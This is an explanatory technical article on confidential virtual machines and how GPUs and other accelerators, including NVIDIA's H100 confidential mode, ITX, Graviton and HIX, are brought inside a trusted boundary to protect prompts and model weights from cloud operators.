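# Confidential virtual machines with GPUs and other accelerators for machine-learning inference

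## Confidential virtual machines and how a virtual machine gets a GPU

A confidential virtual machine is a virtual machine whose memory the operator of the underlying computer cannot read. A virtual machine (VM) is a complete computer imitated in software, with its own operating system, and a cloud company usually runs many of them on one physical server. The program that creates them and gives them memory, processor time and devices is the hypervisor. The host is the server, its operating system, the hypervisor and the administrators. The host can normally read the memory of every VM it runs, but the hardware prevents it from reading a confidential VM's memory. A confidential VM is one kind of trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that can prove what it is running and whose code and data the host cannot read, or alter without detection.

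Machine-learning inference means running a trained model on new input. Large models run on accelerators such as graphics processing units (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor and have their own memory. A GPU receives everything it works on over paths that the host sets up. A confidential VM on its own therefore does not protect the GPU, where most of the computation happens.

### Who wants what hidden

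*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, starts from the needs of the three parties to an inference service. The model owner trained the model, or adapted an existing one with its own data, and wants to keep the weights and architecture secret from the other two. The data owner sends in text, gets an answer back and wants both kept private. The operator supplies the machine. It may rent out bare VMs and accelerators or sell finished inference as a service, and either way it wants to be able to assure its customers that it cannot see their models or data.

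Not every service has to satisfy all three. A hospital that runs a freely downloadable model on rented GPUs needs to protect only its patients' data. A developer that installs a proprietary model in a customer's own data centre is mainly concerned with protecting the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting data and protecting weights as independent aims, and a system can meet either one alone.

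The weights are the numbers that training produced, and the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them. Anyone who copies the weights and knows the architecture (the order and layout of the calculations) has the model. The prompt is the data owner's input, and the output is the model's reply.

The fourth item, the KV cache, is easier to overlook. A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token it processes, every layer computes two lists of numbers, the key and the value, which are used in the calculations for later tokens. The server stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with the text. A model with 32 layers that stores 1,024 numbers for each key and 1,024 for each value, at two bytes per number, uses 128 KiB per token, or about 250 MiB for a prompt of 2,000 tokens. The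 cache is in effect a copy of the prompt, because in the first layer of a standard model a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position. Anyone who has both the cache and the model's weights can compute the keys and values for the whole vocabulary and find the token that matches at each position.

Disk encryption protects all this data in storage, and TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, protects it in transit. Neither protects it during computation, because the GPU multiplies the numbers that represent the prompt by the weights and needs the actual values of both. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, would in principle avoid this problem, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference requires. The server therefore decrypts the data, and the weights, prompts, outputs and KV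 cache stay readable in memory for as long as it computes.

Engineers call this data in use, and confidential VMs address only this situation. In its white paper on the memory protection SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) therefore advises customers to encrypt a protected VM's disks as well.

### How a hypervisor gives a virtual machine a device

Software on the main processor communicates with a device in two ways. It controls the device by reading and writing registers, small control locations that the hardware makes available at ordinary memory addresses. This is called memory-mapped input-output (MMIO). A write to one address might start a copy, and a read from another might return the device's status. MMIO is far too slow for moving gigabytes, so the device transfers bulk data by direct memory access (DMA). The driver, the software that operates the device, prepares a buffer in main memory, puts its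 address and length where the device can find them, and writes to a register to signal that work is waiting. The device then reads or writes the buffer without the processor copying anything.

A hypervisor can emulate a device, presenting a VM with hardware that does not physically exist. When the VM's driver reads or writes one of the device's registers, the processor suspends the VM and passes control to the hypervisor, which inspects the access, imitates the device's response in software and resumes the VM. Emulation suits simple devices such as a basic network card. It is impractical for GPU inference because the CPU would have to do the arithmetic that the GPU was meant to take over.

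Inference services that need full speed therefore use passthrough, which gives the VM direct use of a physical device. The VM runs the normal driver, and most of the driver's register accesses go straight to the hardware. Linux hosts usually set this up with the VFIO framework, and the host carries out every step. An administrator detaches the GPU from the host's own driver and attaches it to VFIO's. The hypervisor opens the device, locates its registers and maps them into the VM's address space. It then gives the host's kernel a list of the memory the device may reach and the addresses at which the device will see it. The example in the Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* maps one megabyte of memory to address zero, as seen by the device. For a VM, the hypervisor normally maps all the memory of the guest (the system inside the VM) at the addresses the guest itself uses, so that an unmodified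 driver works.

Those mappings go into a table used by the IOMMU, hardware that sits between the devices and main memory. The IOMMU translates each address a device issues and blocks the access if the table has no entry for it. Without this check, a VM could program its GPU to read any part of the server's memory, which is why the Linux kernel documentation ranks DMA as by far the most critical aspect of device security. Slides from the KVM Forum talk *AMD vIOMMU* (2020) show the host's table translating guest addresses into physical ones on AMD machines.

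The IOMMU's protection has gaps. Some devices behind a common bridge or on the same card can exchange data without the traffic reaching the IOMMU. Linux therefore sorts devices into groups that it can isolate from the rest of the system, and each group must have a single owner. More importantly for confidential VMs, the IOMMU protects the host and its other VMs from the device, but it does not protect a VM from the host, because the host writes the IOMMU's table.

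Whole-device passthrough dedicates one GPU to each VM. Single Root I/O Virtualization (SR-IOV), a feature of the PCI Express standard by which accelerators connect to the processor, makes one device appear as several. The host's driver keeps the physical function, through which it configures the device as a whole, and the hypervisor assigns virtual functions, each with its own registers and DMA, to separate VMs. This sharing requires more trust in the host, because the host keeps a working control channel into a device that a VM is using.

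### How AMD and Intel close a virtual machine's memory

AMD built its protection in three stages. Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), introduced in 2016, gives each VM its own encryption key. A hardware random-number generator produces the key, which stays in registers that software cannot read directly. The processor encrypts what the VM writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the VM reads it back, so a hypervisor that reads the same location gets only ciphertext. In 2017 AMD added a feature that encrypts the VM's processor registers at every switch from the VM to the hypervisor.

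The host could still tamper with memory. A hypervisor without the key can overwrite a page with junk, or save a page's ciphertext and restore it later, so that the VM uses stale data without detecting the change. The third stage, SEV-SNP (SNP stands for Secure Nested Paging), addresses this with the Reverse Map Table, which has one entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory that VMs may use. The entry records whether the page belongs to the hypervisor, a particular VM, or the security processor built into AMD's chips. If the page belongs to a VM, the entry also records the guest address at which the page must appear. The hardware checks the entry at the end of address translation and allows only the page's owner to write to it.

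If the hypervisor tries to write into a VM's page, the lookup finds a different owner and the processor raises a fault. If the hypervisor instead swaps in another physical page without the VM's knowledge, the VM's next access causes an exception, because the VM hasn't confirmed the new page. Only the VM itself can confirm a page, using a special instruction. AMD's stated aim is that a VM reading a private page either sees the value it last wrote there or gets an exception. In the same white paper, AMD warns that actual products may fall short of what the paper describes.

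Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) achieve much the same result differently. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a small piece of software called the TDX module runs in a special processor mode between the host and the VM and manages their separation. The processor reserves a set of encryption keys for confidential VMs, and only code in that mode can use them. TDX also changes how VMs access emulated devices. Such an access normally traps into the hypervisor, which would expose the VM's registers to the host. Under TDX, the exception goes to the VM's own kernel, which works out what the access was meant to do and sends the host a request with only those details. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) protects VMs called Realms, whose memory is cryptographically isolated from the rest of the system, according to Arm's *What are bounce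 buffers?*.

AMD's and Intel's designs both divide a VM's memory into private and shared parts. The VM chooses between them page by page, with a bit in its own page tables. Private memory gets the full protection. The VM needs shared memory, which the host can read and change, to exchange data with the outside world.

### Why passthrough and a closed memory conflict

Passthrough depends on the host to detach the device, map its registers and fill in the IOMMU's table, but the threat model for a confidential VM counts the host as an attacker. AMD also assumes that PCI devices may be malicious and may conspire with the hypervisor.

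AMD (2023), in a paper on extending SEV-SNP's protection to devices, explains that the hardware treats every access by a device as if the host's software had made it. The host can still pass a GPU through to the VM, but the GPU can reach only shared memory. TDX has the same limit. Shutemov (2022), in *x86/kvm*, an Intel patch to the Linux kernel, states that a TDX guest must mark all pages it uses for DMA as shared. The usual workaround is an extra copy, which moves data between private memory and a shared area called the bounce buffer.

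This default is inconvenient but sound, because the host chooses which physical device the VM receives and controls the IOMMU. If any passed-through device could read private memory, a dishonest operator could attach a device of its own making and use it to read the VM's memory. A VM therefore needs evidence that a GPU is genuine and correctly set up before it can safely give the GPU access to its memory. It cannot rely on the host's assurance, so it uses attestation to get this evidence.

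The restriction is a limited problem for disks and network cards, because the VM can encrypt data before placing it in shared memory and the device can store or send it without decrypting it. AMD points out that GPUs and machine-learning accelerators are a harder case because they process plaintext. They therefore have to take part in the encryption that protects the data in transit.

Intel describes the same gap. *Exploring IO Support for Virtualization Based Trusted Execution Environment* (Wu, 2022) lists the weaknesses of direct device access at the time: shared memory was exposed to the hypervisor, the physical link was unprotected, and the VM could not trust the IOMMU. The first generation of confidential VMs left devices and accelerators entirely outside the trust boundary, according to an Intel white paper on the software changes needed to bring them inside.

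### One prompt and seven places to read it

For example, a clinic might send a 2,000-token discharge letter to a service that writes summaries. The service runs in an ordinary VM with one passed-through GPU, on the operator's server. The model is small, with 8 billion weights of two bytes each, or 16 GB. The host can access the letter, the weights or both at seven points.

1. The end of the encrypted connection. The letter arrives under TLS. If a front end run by the operator, such as a load balancer, decrypts it and forwards it, the operator has the text before the VM does. If the TLS connection ends inside the VM, the host sees only ciphertext at this point.

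2. The VM's main memory and registers. When the service started, the VM read the encrypted weights from disk and decrypted them into its memory, where the decryption key also lay. The letter now joins them. The host can read any page of an ordinary VM, and it sees the contents of the processor's registers whenever the VM hands over control.

3. The transfer buffer. The GPU's driver sets aside memory for DMA. The 16 GB of weights passed through it in pieces at start-up, and the letter follows in the form of token numbers, which anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn back into words. In an ordinary VM this buffer is simply part of main memory. It needs a number of its own because in a confidential VM it has to be shared.

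4. The IOMMU's table. The GPU asks for the buffer by its address, and the IOMMU translates that address with a table that the host wrote. The host can redirect an entry to a page of its choosing, and the summary that the GPU writes back then lands in the host's hands. It can also feed the GPU a different input, or open the buffer to a second device.

5. The PCI Express link. Weights and token numbers cross from the processor to the GPU unencrypted, sometimes through switches. A person with physical access can record the signals, and a malicious device on the same fabric can intercept traffic or pose as the GPU.

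6. The GPU's registers. The driver announces each piece of work through them. The hypervisor mapped these registers into the VM, so it can map them for the host as well, or withdraw the mapping and inspect each access as it would for an emulated device. The accesses give away commands and buffer addresses. GPUs commonly expose a window onto their own memory in the same manner, and that window leads directly to the last point.

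7. The GPU's memory. Here lie the full set of weights, the KV cache of about 250 MiB, the intermediate results and the summary as it takes shape. Besides the window, the host may have debugging features at its disposal. Pattern Labs and Anthropic single out memory dumps and performance counters as ways round an accelerator's protection. If nothing clears the memory when the VM shuts down, the next user of the GPU may find the contents still there.

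The finished summary travels back along the same route and meets the same risks in reverse order.

If the operator moves this service into a confidential VM and changes nothing else, point 2 is closed, and so is point 1 if TLS ends inside the VM. Point 4 is only partly closed, because the host can no longer give a device access to private memory but still controls the mappings of shared memory. Points 3, 5, 6 and 7 stay open. This gives the model owner almost no protection, since the entire model passes through these points at start-up. Encrypting the contents of the transfer buffer would hide them at points 3 and 5, but only if the GPU can hold a key that the host does not have and block access to its registers and memory while it works on the decrypted data.

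## Four ways to include an accelerator in the protected boundary

Pattern Labs and Anthropic classify confidential inference systems by whether the accelerator can hold a secret key and shut out the host while it works. An accelerator with native support can decrypt data, isolate it and attest to its own state. It can serve as the only TEE in the system, or it can share an encrypted channel with a TEE on the processor. If the accelerator lacks these features, or the operator leaves them off, the designers have to "bridge" the device to the processor's TEE. They can use hardware that lets only the TEE access the device, or they can draw the boundary around a whole VM and include the device in it.

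The classification covers one accelerator attached to one host. Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic leave connections between accelerators out of scope.

### The accelerator as the only TEE

In this design the processor never handles readable data. The data owner and the model owner encrypt everything with keys that only the accelerator can obtain, and software on the host just forwards the ciphertext. The host needs no TEE, so it can be an ordinary server with an ordinary hypervisor.

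Microsoft Research and the chip company Graphcore built a design of this kind, called IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), into Graphcore's GC200 Intelligence Processing Unit, an AI accelerator with 1,472 cores and about 900 MB of on-chip memory. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2022) describes how it runs a job. A separate security chip on the board waits until no transfers are in progress, switches the accelerator into a trusted mode and wipes its memory. The host then cannot reach the accelerator's memory or configuration registers, and leaving trusted mode requires a reset that erases the keys and the memory. The security chip measures the registers and signs a report on them and on the job. The owners check this report before they send their keys.

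Encryption engines on the accelerator then decrypt data arriving from the host and encrypt data leaving the accelerator. The data travels in frames of at most one kilobyte. Each frame carries an authentication tag and a value that fixes its place in the sequence, so the accelerator can detect a frame that the host has altered or swapped.

ITX would close all seven points at which the host could read the clinic's letter or the model's weights, but the clinic would have to split the letter into tokens itself. That step requires the plaintext, so nothing on the host can do it. In ITX, data providers prepare and encrypt their data on their own machines. The parties still have to trust the accelerator, the security chip and its firmware, and Graphcore as the issuer of the certificates. They also rely on the compiler to translate the model correctly, although parties who distrust one another can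 each compile it and compare the results.

*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, the published version of the work by Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, reports an overhead of less than 5 per cent on a development board. The board was also up to 17 times as fast as a system that did all the work on processors protected by SEV-SNP. These results were measured on real chips, but for training. Inference on a large model would reach a memory limit that the tests did not. The clinic's model takes up 16 GB, so its weights alone would fill 18 of these chips unless the host kept streaming them in. The prototype also does not encrypt the links between chips and leaves the link to the security chip exposed. Vaswani and colleagues regard both as faults of the prototype that a later generation could fix.

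### A TEE at each end of an encrypted channel

Most inference services need the processor to handle unencrypted data, because software there splits the text into tokens, schedules requests and turns the model's output back into text. If the processor has a TEE too, that software can decrypt the data inside the TEE, encrypt it again with a key shared with the accelerator, and put the result in a bounce buffer. The data is then in plaintext in the processor's TEE and in the accelerator, but stays encrypted as it moves between them.

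*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) describes what a GPU would need to be included in the protected boundary. The application runs in an enclave under Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects a single process instead of a whole VM. The GPU contains a secret key from the factory, which it uses to certify a signing key that it generates each time it starts. To open a secure channel, the application supplies its own public key. The GPU's command processor, the unit that receives work from the driver, generates a new channel key, encrypts it with the application's public key and signs the reply. The application checks the signature, then encrypts all its subsequent commands and data. A counter in the encryption reveals any command that the host has dropped, repeated or reordered.

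Graviton keeps the GPU's driver outside the TEE, whereas a confidential VM runs it inside. A driver normally writes the GPU's page tables, so a hostile one could map one program's memory into another program's address space. Graviton's driver still controls where data goes, but it must send the command processor a request to make the page-table entry. The command processor records which channel owns each 4-kilobyte page of protected GPU memory, much as AMD's Reverse Map Table records the owners of main memory, and rejects any request that conflicts with the record. The record takes 12 MB on a GPU with 6 GB of memory. The GPU also blocks the host from reading protected memory through the device's registers.

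Data in GPU memory is plaintext, which Volos and colleagues accept because server GPUs have memory stacked in the same package as their processor cores, where the connections are extremely hard to tap. The design closes all seven points if that assumption holds and the TLS connection ends inside the processor's TEE. It requires more trust than ITX does, because the user depends on two chips, their firmware and all the software in the processor's TEE. With a confidential VM, that software consists of an operating system, the GPU driver and the inference server.

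NVIDIA's confidential mode, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite as their example of native support, uses the same arrangement with a confidential VM instead of the enclave. Graviton was never built as a chip. Volos and colleagues emulated its new features on existing NVIDIA GPUs and measured an overhead of 17 to 33 per cent on machine-learning benchmarks, mostly from encryption and decryption.

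Encrypting the channel does not hide the timing or size of messages. In *Telekine*, Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020) criticised the GPU TEE proposals of the time for not addressing side channels, and demonstrated a new attack to show how serious the problem was. The criticism is fair of Graviton and ITX, since both put timing attacks out of scope.

### Hardware that admits only the TEE

An accelerator without security features executes commands from any software that can reach its registers, so a bridged design has to control which software can reach them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest restricting access to code running on the processor cores assigned to the TEE. They also suggest one-way memory, such as an input area that outside software can write to but only the accelerator can read.

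Jang, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs*, put such a gate around an unmodified GPU. In their design, called HIX, the essential parts of the GPU driver move out of the operating system and into an SGX enclave. The enclave uses new processor instructions to register itself as the GPU's owner, and registration triggers two protections:

- The processor checks every new address mapping that leads to the GPU's registers, and rejects it unless it belongs to the owning enclave and matches the registered addresses.
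- The PCIe root complex, the component that connects the processor to its PCI Express devices, freezes the routing to the GPU and discards any later attempt to change it.

The enclave then resets the GPU and checks its built-in firmware. If the operating system kills the enclave, nobody can use the GPU again until a full restart clears its memory.

HIX also encrypts bulk data, which its category does not require. As in a confidential VM, the memory used for DMA lies outside the protected area, so the application encrypts its data before sending it, and a program on the GPU decrypts it. Commands go through the GPU's registers, and only the gate protects them.

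Jang and colleagues tested HIX on an emulated machine connected to a real graphics card with 1.5 GB of memory. The slowdown depended on how much the GPU computed for each byte it received. Adding two large matrices took 4.9 seconds instead of 2.1, while multiplying matrices of the same size took only about 6 per cent longer. The average slowdown on a set of standard GPU benchmarks was 26.8 per cent. A language model already in GPU memory should behave more like the multiplication, because the clinic's letter is only about 8 kilobytes of token numbers (at four bytes each) and the GPU performs roughly 8 billion multiplications for every token.

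HIX leaves the GPU unchanged but requires changes to the processor, which manufacturers cannot make to servers already in use. In *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor*, Wu, Tian and Kim object to earlier designs for this reason and propose building a GPU TEE from existing processor enclaves, without changing the processor or the GPU.

### The whole virtual machine as the TEE

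In the last option, the entire VM is the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the accelerator is then inside the boundary by definition and needs no special handling. However, defining the boundary this way does not stop the host from reading GPU memory. Under SEV-SNP or TDX, where the hypervisor is one of the attackers, an ordinary GPU passed through to the VM leaves points 3, 5, 6 and 7 of the clinic's example open.

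This option makes sense only where the hypervisor is trusted and gives administrators no access to a customer's VM or its devices. The hypervisor can then keep everyone else from accessing the transfer buffer, the IOMMU's table, the registers and the window onto GPU memory. The user has to trust the hypervisor, the company that writes and runs it, and the physical security of the building.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic name one drawback, the amount of software inside the boundary. A flaw in the VM's operating system, or in any service running on it, could expose the plaintext. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), Anthropic's own account of its research, describes reducing that risk by splitting the inference server in two. Most of the server runs as untrusted software and handles only encrypted data. A small loader runs in a separate VM, isolated by the hypervisor.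 It decrypts the weights and prompts, passes them to the accelerator and encrypts the results. The loader looks like an accelerator to the rest of the server. It runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which signs code only after several engineers have reviewed it. Engineers can therefore change the larger part of the server often without putting the data at risk.

The loader does not protect against the hypervisor beneath it. Anthropic writes that the features needed to share encrypted host memory with an accelerator are not yet well established, and that until they are, it will rely on its compute providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records a hash of each piece of software as a machine starts, provides evidence that the right loader is running. Anthropic presented the design in June 2025 as early research, and urged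 hardware designers who had not yet built confidential computing into their chips to do so.

### A malicious administrator and a probe on the bus

The table compares the four designs. Its last column uses the numbering from the clinic example. Point 1, where the TLS connection ends, closes only if the client's encryption extends into a TEE.

| Design | Where plaintext exists | Link that may carry plaintext | What the user must trust | Points closed |
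|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator as the only TEE (ITX) | Accelerator | None between host and accelerator | The accelerator, its firmware and maker, the compiler | 1 to 7 |
| A TEE at each end (Graviton, NVIDIA's confidential mode) | Processor's TEE and accelerator | None between processor and accelerator | Both chips, their firmware and makers, all software in the processor's TEE | 1 to 7 |
| Hardware that admits only the TEE (HIX) | Processor's TEE and accelerator | PCI Express, for anything that software has not encrypted | The processor, the driver in the TEE, the GPU, everyone with physical access | 1 to 4 and 6; 7 against software only |
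| Whole VM as the TEE (Anthropic's loader) | VM and accelerator | PCI Express | The hypervisor and its operator, all software in the VM, everyone with physical access | 1 to 4 and 6; 7 against software only |

Suppose an administrator at the clinic's provider turns malicious and has full control of the host's software, but no access to the machine room. Under ITX or Graviton, this person can copy every buffer and redirect every transfer but gets only ciphertext. HIX also withstands this attack, because its designers assumed a hostile operating system. The whole-VM design withstands it only if the administrator's control excludes the hypervisor. An administrator who can install a modified hypervisor can map the GPU's memory into their own program and copy the weights.

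A technician with a probe on the PCI Express link can read its traffic without a password. In a bridged design without encryption, the probe records all 16 GB of weights when the service starts, and then the token numbers of every letter and every summary. A probe connected after start-up misses the weights until the next restart. HIX would hide the bulk data from this technician, but not the commands. A more capable device could also send its own requests to the GPU. Jang and colleagues concede that such injected packets would defeat HIX, because its gate controls only the traffic that passes through the processor, and they leave physical attacks out of scope. With ITX or Graviton, the same equipment captures ciphertext and the timing and size of the messages, and the authentication tags reveal any tampering.

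Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that bridging is "not airtight" because data travels from the processor to the GPU without encryption, and they give side-channel attacks as an example. That example understates the problem, because an attacker who taps the unencrypted link can read the data directly instead of reconstructing it from side-channel leaks. They add that a bridged system needs isolation inside the accelerator, memory encryption and a way to switch off the accelerator's debugging features, and a device without native support may have none of these.

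Bridging may still suit a hospital that trusts its provider's physical security and worries mainly about stolen passwords, but it is less suitable for the owner of a very capable model. A RAND report on model weights, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite, defines five levels of security. The top two are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states, and both require a TEE with protection against physical attack.

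### Operators that build their own hardware

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs its cloud servers on the Nitro System, which moves virtualization work onto dedicated hardware and software that AWS designed. In a statement quoted by AWSInsider (2024), AWS says that no mechanism exists for any Amazon employee to access a Nitro instance (AWS's term for a rented VM) or the data that customers send to an accelerator. The statement covers instances with NVIDIA GPUs or AWS's own Inferentia and Trainium chips. AWS repeats the claim on its confidential computing page. The claim is about access, so it could be true even if plaintext crossed the PCI Express link. Judged by this claim alone, these instances belong with the whole-VM designs.

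Customers have several kinds of evidence for the claim, but none is conclusive. AWS includes the guarantee in its service terms, which gives customers a legal remedy but no technical proof. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the Nitro System's security claims in 2023. Slides from AWS (2026) list that review and a newer component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, which AWS says provides formally verified isolation between VMs. A formal proof can rule out whole classes of software error, but it doesn't protect against a probe attached to a circuit board.

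Since September 2025 customers have also been able to check part of the system themselves, using the attestation that AWS (2025) announced for its instances, including those with GPUs and AI chips. Customers could already configure an instance to lock out their own administrators, but they could not verify that a given instance was set up that way. *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* explains that the customer builds a machine image for the purpose and calculates its reference measurement. A TPM in the Nitro System then supplies signed evidence of the instance's software, drivers and boot process. A hospital could use this to check what a model developer has installed on a rented machine. The evidence is weaker about AWS itself, because AWS designed and operates the component that produces it.

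The same difficulty arises with Google and Apple. Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025, which runs Gemini models on Google's TPUs for tasks too demanding for a phone. The phone verifies the servers by attestation before sending anything. The system belongs with Graviton and NVIDIA's confidential mode if an encrypted channel connects the processor's TEE to the TPU, and is a bridged design otherwise. In either case, Google makes the accelerator, runs the servers and owns the model.

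Private Cloud Compute, as Apple introduced it in 2024, fits this classification only loosely because it does not rent out VMs. Its servers use Apple's own chips, in which the processor, the GPU and a neural-network accelerator share memory. Transfers between the processor and the accelerator, which are a major difficulty in other designs, stay inside the chip package because they do not cross a PCI Express link. Apple records its server software images in a public log and releases them for researchers to inspect. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running logged software can read it. Users can therefore find out which software handles their data, but they still have to trust Apple that the hardware works as it claims.

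## How a GPU in confidential mode protects its memory and traffic

NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU of the Hopper generation, was the first commercial GPU that could hold a secret key and block access by its host. It works with a confidential VM under AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX, so an encrypted channel connects two TEEs, as in Graviton. Users can turn the protection on without changing their programs.

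The inner workings are harder to examine because NVIDIA keeps the GPU's firmware closed, along with most of CUDA, its software for running programs on GPUs. It does publish overviews, patents and the source code of part of its driver. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the design in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). They added logging code to the open parts of the driver, which run inside the confidential VM, and recorded the driver's exchanges with the GPU's internal processors. For the closed parts, they loaded modified libraries and captured calls to the encryption library. They compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a malicious host would.

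Gu and colleagues ran their experiments on one H100 with 80 GB of memory, in a server with SEV-SNP. None of their methods shows what happens inside the chip, so the roles they assign to its processors are inferences from the messages that go in and out.

### From reset to a running GPU

The host chooses whether the GPU starts in confidential mode. According to *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a talk from NVIDIA and Microsoft (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), the host writes the setting into a small memory chip attached to the GPU. The baseboard management controller, a separate computer in the server for remote administration, can also write it. The setting takes effect at the next reset, and nobody can change it while the GPU is running. An untrusted host gains little from this choice, because the GPU's signed report records the mode and a customer who checks the report will notice if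 the host has left the protection off.

At each reset, firmware on the GPU erases the memory and internal state that the last user left behind. It then sets up a firewall against outside access and opens the PCI Express connection last, so the host cannot reach the GPU's registers or memory until the erasure is complete.

The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, because a host that could install its own firmware could bypass these protections. Besides its arithmetic cores, the chip contains several small processors that start one after another, beginning with the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). Code in the FSP's read-only memory, which cannot be altered after manufacture, checks the signature on the rest of the FSP's firmware. Some boards also have a Microchip controller that independently checks the same firmware.

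The FSP then helps to start the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources and takes commands from the driver. The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, so NVIDIA can update it with each release. Gu and colleagues traced how this firmware gets into the GPU. The driver unpacks a small loader and a larger main program and puts both in shared memory, where the host can read and alter them. It sends the FSP the loader's address, hashes, public keys and signatures. The FSP copies the loader into the GPU, verifies the signature and lets it run. The loader reserves some GPU memory, copies the main program there, verifies it and starts it. The GPU copies each program before checking it, so the host cannot swap in a different image between the check and the start.

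The next processor, SEC2, can decrypt and verify data but cannot encrypt it. Gu and colleagues conclude, mostly from patents, that SEC2 sets aside the protected GPU memory, switches the GPU into confidential mode and produces the signed report. They note that, according to the 2023 talk, the FSP sets up the mode and handles attestation. They think the difference doesn't affect security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That seems right, since a customer has to trust NVIDIA's firmware on both anyway, but the disagreement shows how little of the design an outsider can confirm.

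The start-up order is also partly hidden. An NVIDIA engineer wrote on the company's forum that the FSP starts first, then the GSP, then SEC2, but the hand-over from the GSP to SEC2 happens inside the chip. The driver's code suggests that on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, SEC2, rather than the FSP, can start the GSP.

The GPU's copy engines are DMA units that move data between main memory and GPU memory. They contain hardware for AES, the standard cipher that encrypts this traffic. The H100 has eight logical copy engines for encrypted transfers, meaning eight units that software can address when it requests a copy.

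### Protected memory and what keeps the host out of it

Most of the GPU's memory becomes protected GPU memory, which NVIDIA calls the compute protected region. The firewall stops the host from reaching this region over PCI Express and other GPUs from reaching it over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. Once the arithmetic cores have started working on protected data, any attempt they make to read or write outside this region fails with a memory fault. Without this rule, a bug in code that the customer trusts could write the clinic's letter to an address that the host can read.

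Copy engines are the exception, because data must enter and leave protected memory. A copy engine's hardware encrypts data as it moves out, and decrypts incoming data and checks that nobody has altered it. A small part of the GPU's memory stays open to outside access and holds encrypted command buffers and encrypted data in transit between GPUs.

Sources disagree about whether data stays encrypted in the GPU's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that prompts, weights and the KV cache do. An NVIDIA white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), suggests the same by mentioning keys that encrypt and decrypt the memories of the VM and the GPU. Gu and colleagues, however, write that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory when the GPU works on them.

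The evidence favours Gu and colleagues. Asad and Grunseid set out to measure speed and say they took the security guarantee as given, so their sentence about GPU memory is not a finding. Nertney and Mandakolathur themselves describe the GPU decrypting data as it brings the data into protected memory, before any processing. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud say that hardware firewalls protect that memory, and that this lets the GPU work at full speed. The GPU's memory is therefore in plaintext, and only access control protects it. The VM's private memory and the traffic over the PCI Express link are encrypted.

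The VM's private data is encrypted in main memory but not in GPU memory, because the two memories are exposed to different physical attacks. Main memory sits on removable modules, and a technician can put a probe between a module and its socket. The H100's memory is in the same package as the processor. Like Graviton's designers, NVIDIA leaves this memory in plaintext because its threat model excludes attacks that open the package, which are likely to destroy the chip. If a flaw in the firmware or the firewall lets the host into protected GPU memory, however, the host can read the weights there, whereas it would get only ciphertext by reading the VM's private pages from the main memory modules.

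The firewall also has to cover the GPU's registers, because many of them configure the protections just described. The host normally reaches these registers through BAR0, a 16 MB window of addresses. In confidential mode, the BAR0 decoupler blocks most of the window but leaves some registers open so that the host can still perform operations such as resetting the GPU.

NVIDIA has not published which registers stay open or what they do, so Gu and colleagues counted them. Their program read the whole window in steps of four bytes, about 4.2 million reads, first with confidential mode off and then with it on:

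| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 12% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

In slides for the 2026 conference version of *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) summarise this as the decoupler hiding 99.78 per cent of control registers. That figure slightly overstates the decoupler's effect, because most of the window returned errors or zeros even without it. A fairer measure is the drop in the number of fields that gave the host a value, from roughly 333,000 to 1,042, or about 99.7 per cent. A zero in the scan may mean that the register is blocked, doesn't exist or really contains zero. The program also only read the registers, so it could not show which ones the host can still write to. Gu and colleagues found no attack through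 the remaining 1,042 fields, but they ask NVIDIA to document them and explain why they need to stay open.

Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud also presented a way to divide one H100 among several confidential VMs. Each VM would get a virtual function, as in ordinary SR-IOV, and its own section of the GPU, with extra hardware protection between the sections. The hypervisor would create the sections but could not read them. Two years later, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed only arrangements in which a single VM has one or more whole GPUs.

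### Erasing data and switching off measurement

One customer's model weights must not remain on a cloud GPU when the next customer uses it. When the VM and its driver shut down, the GPU locks itself until the next reset, so the host cannot get at the data by delaying the reset. At the reset, the firmware erases all memory, registers, session keys and other secrets before it reopens the PCI Express connection. It does this whichever mode the GPU was in and whichever it is entering, so the host cannot get at the data by restarting the GPU with confidential mode off.

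Because of the lock, the driver can start only once per GPU reset. NVIDIA's driver usually unloads when no program is using the GPU, which in confidential mode would destroy the session and require another reset. Operators therefore use a persistence mode to keep the driver loaded.

A separate mechanism clears memory while the VM is running. When a program frees GPU memory, the driver can send signed commands to SEC2 to overwrite it. This prevents another program in the same VM from finding the first program's data there.

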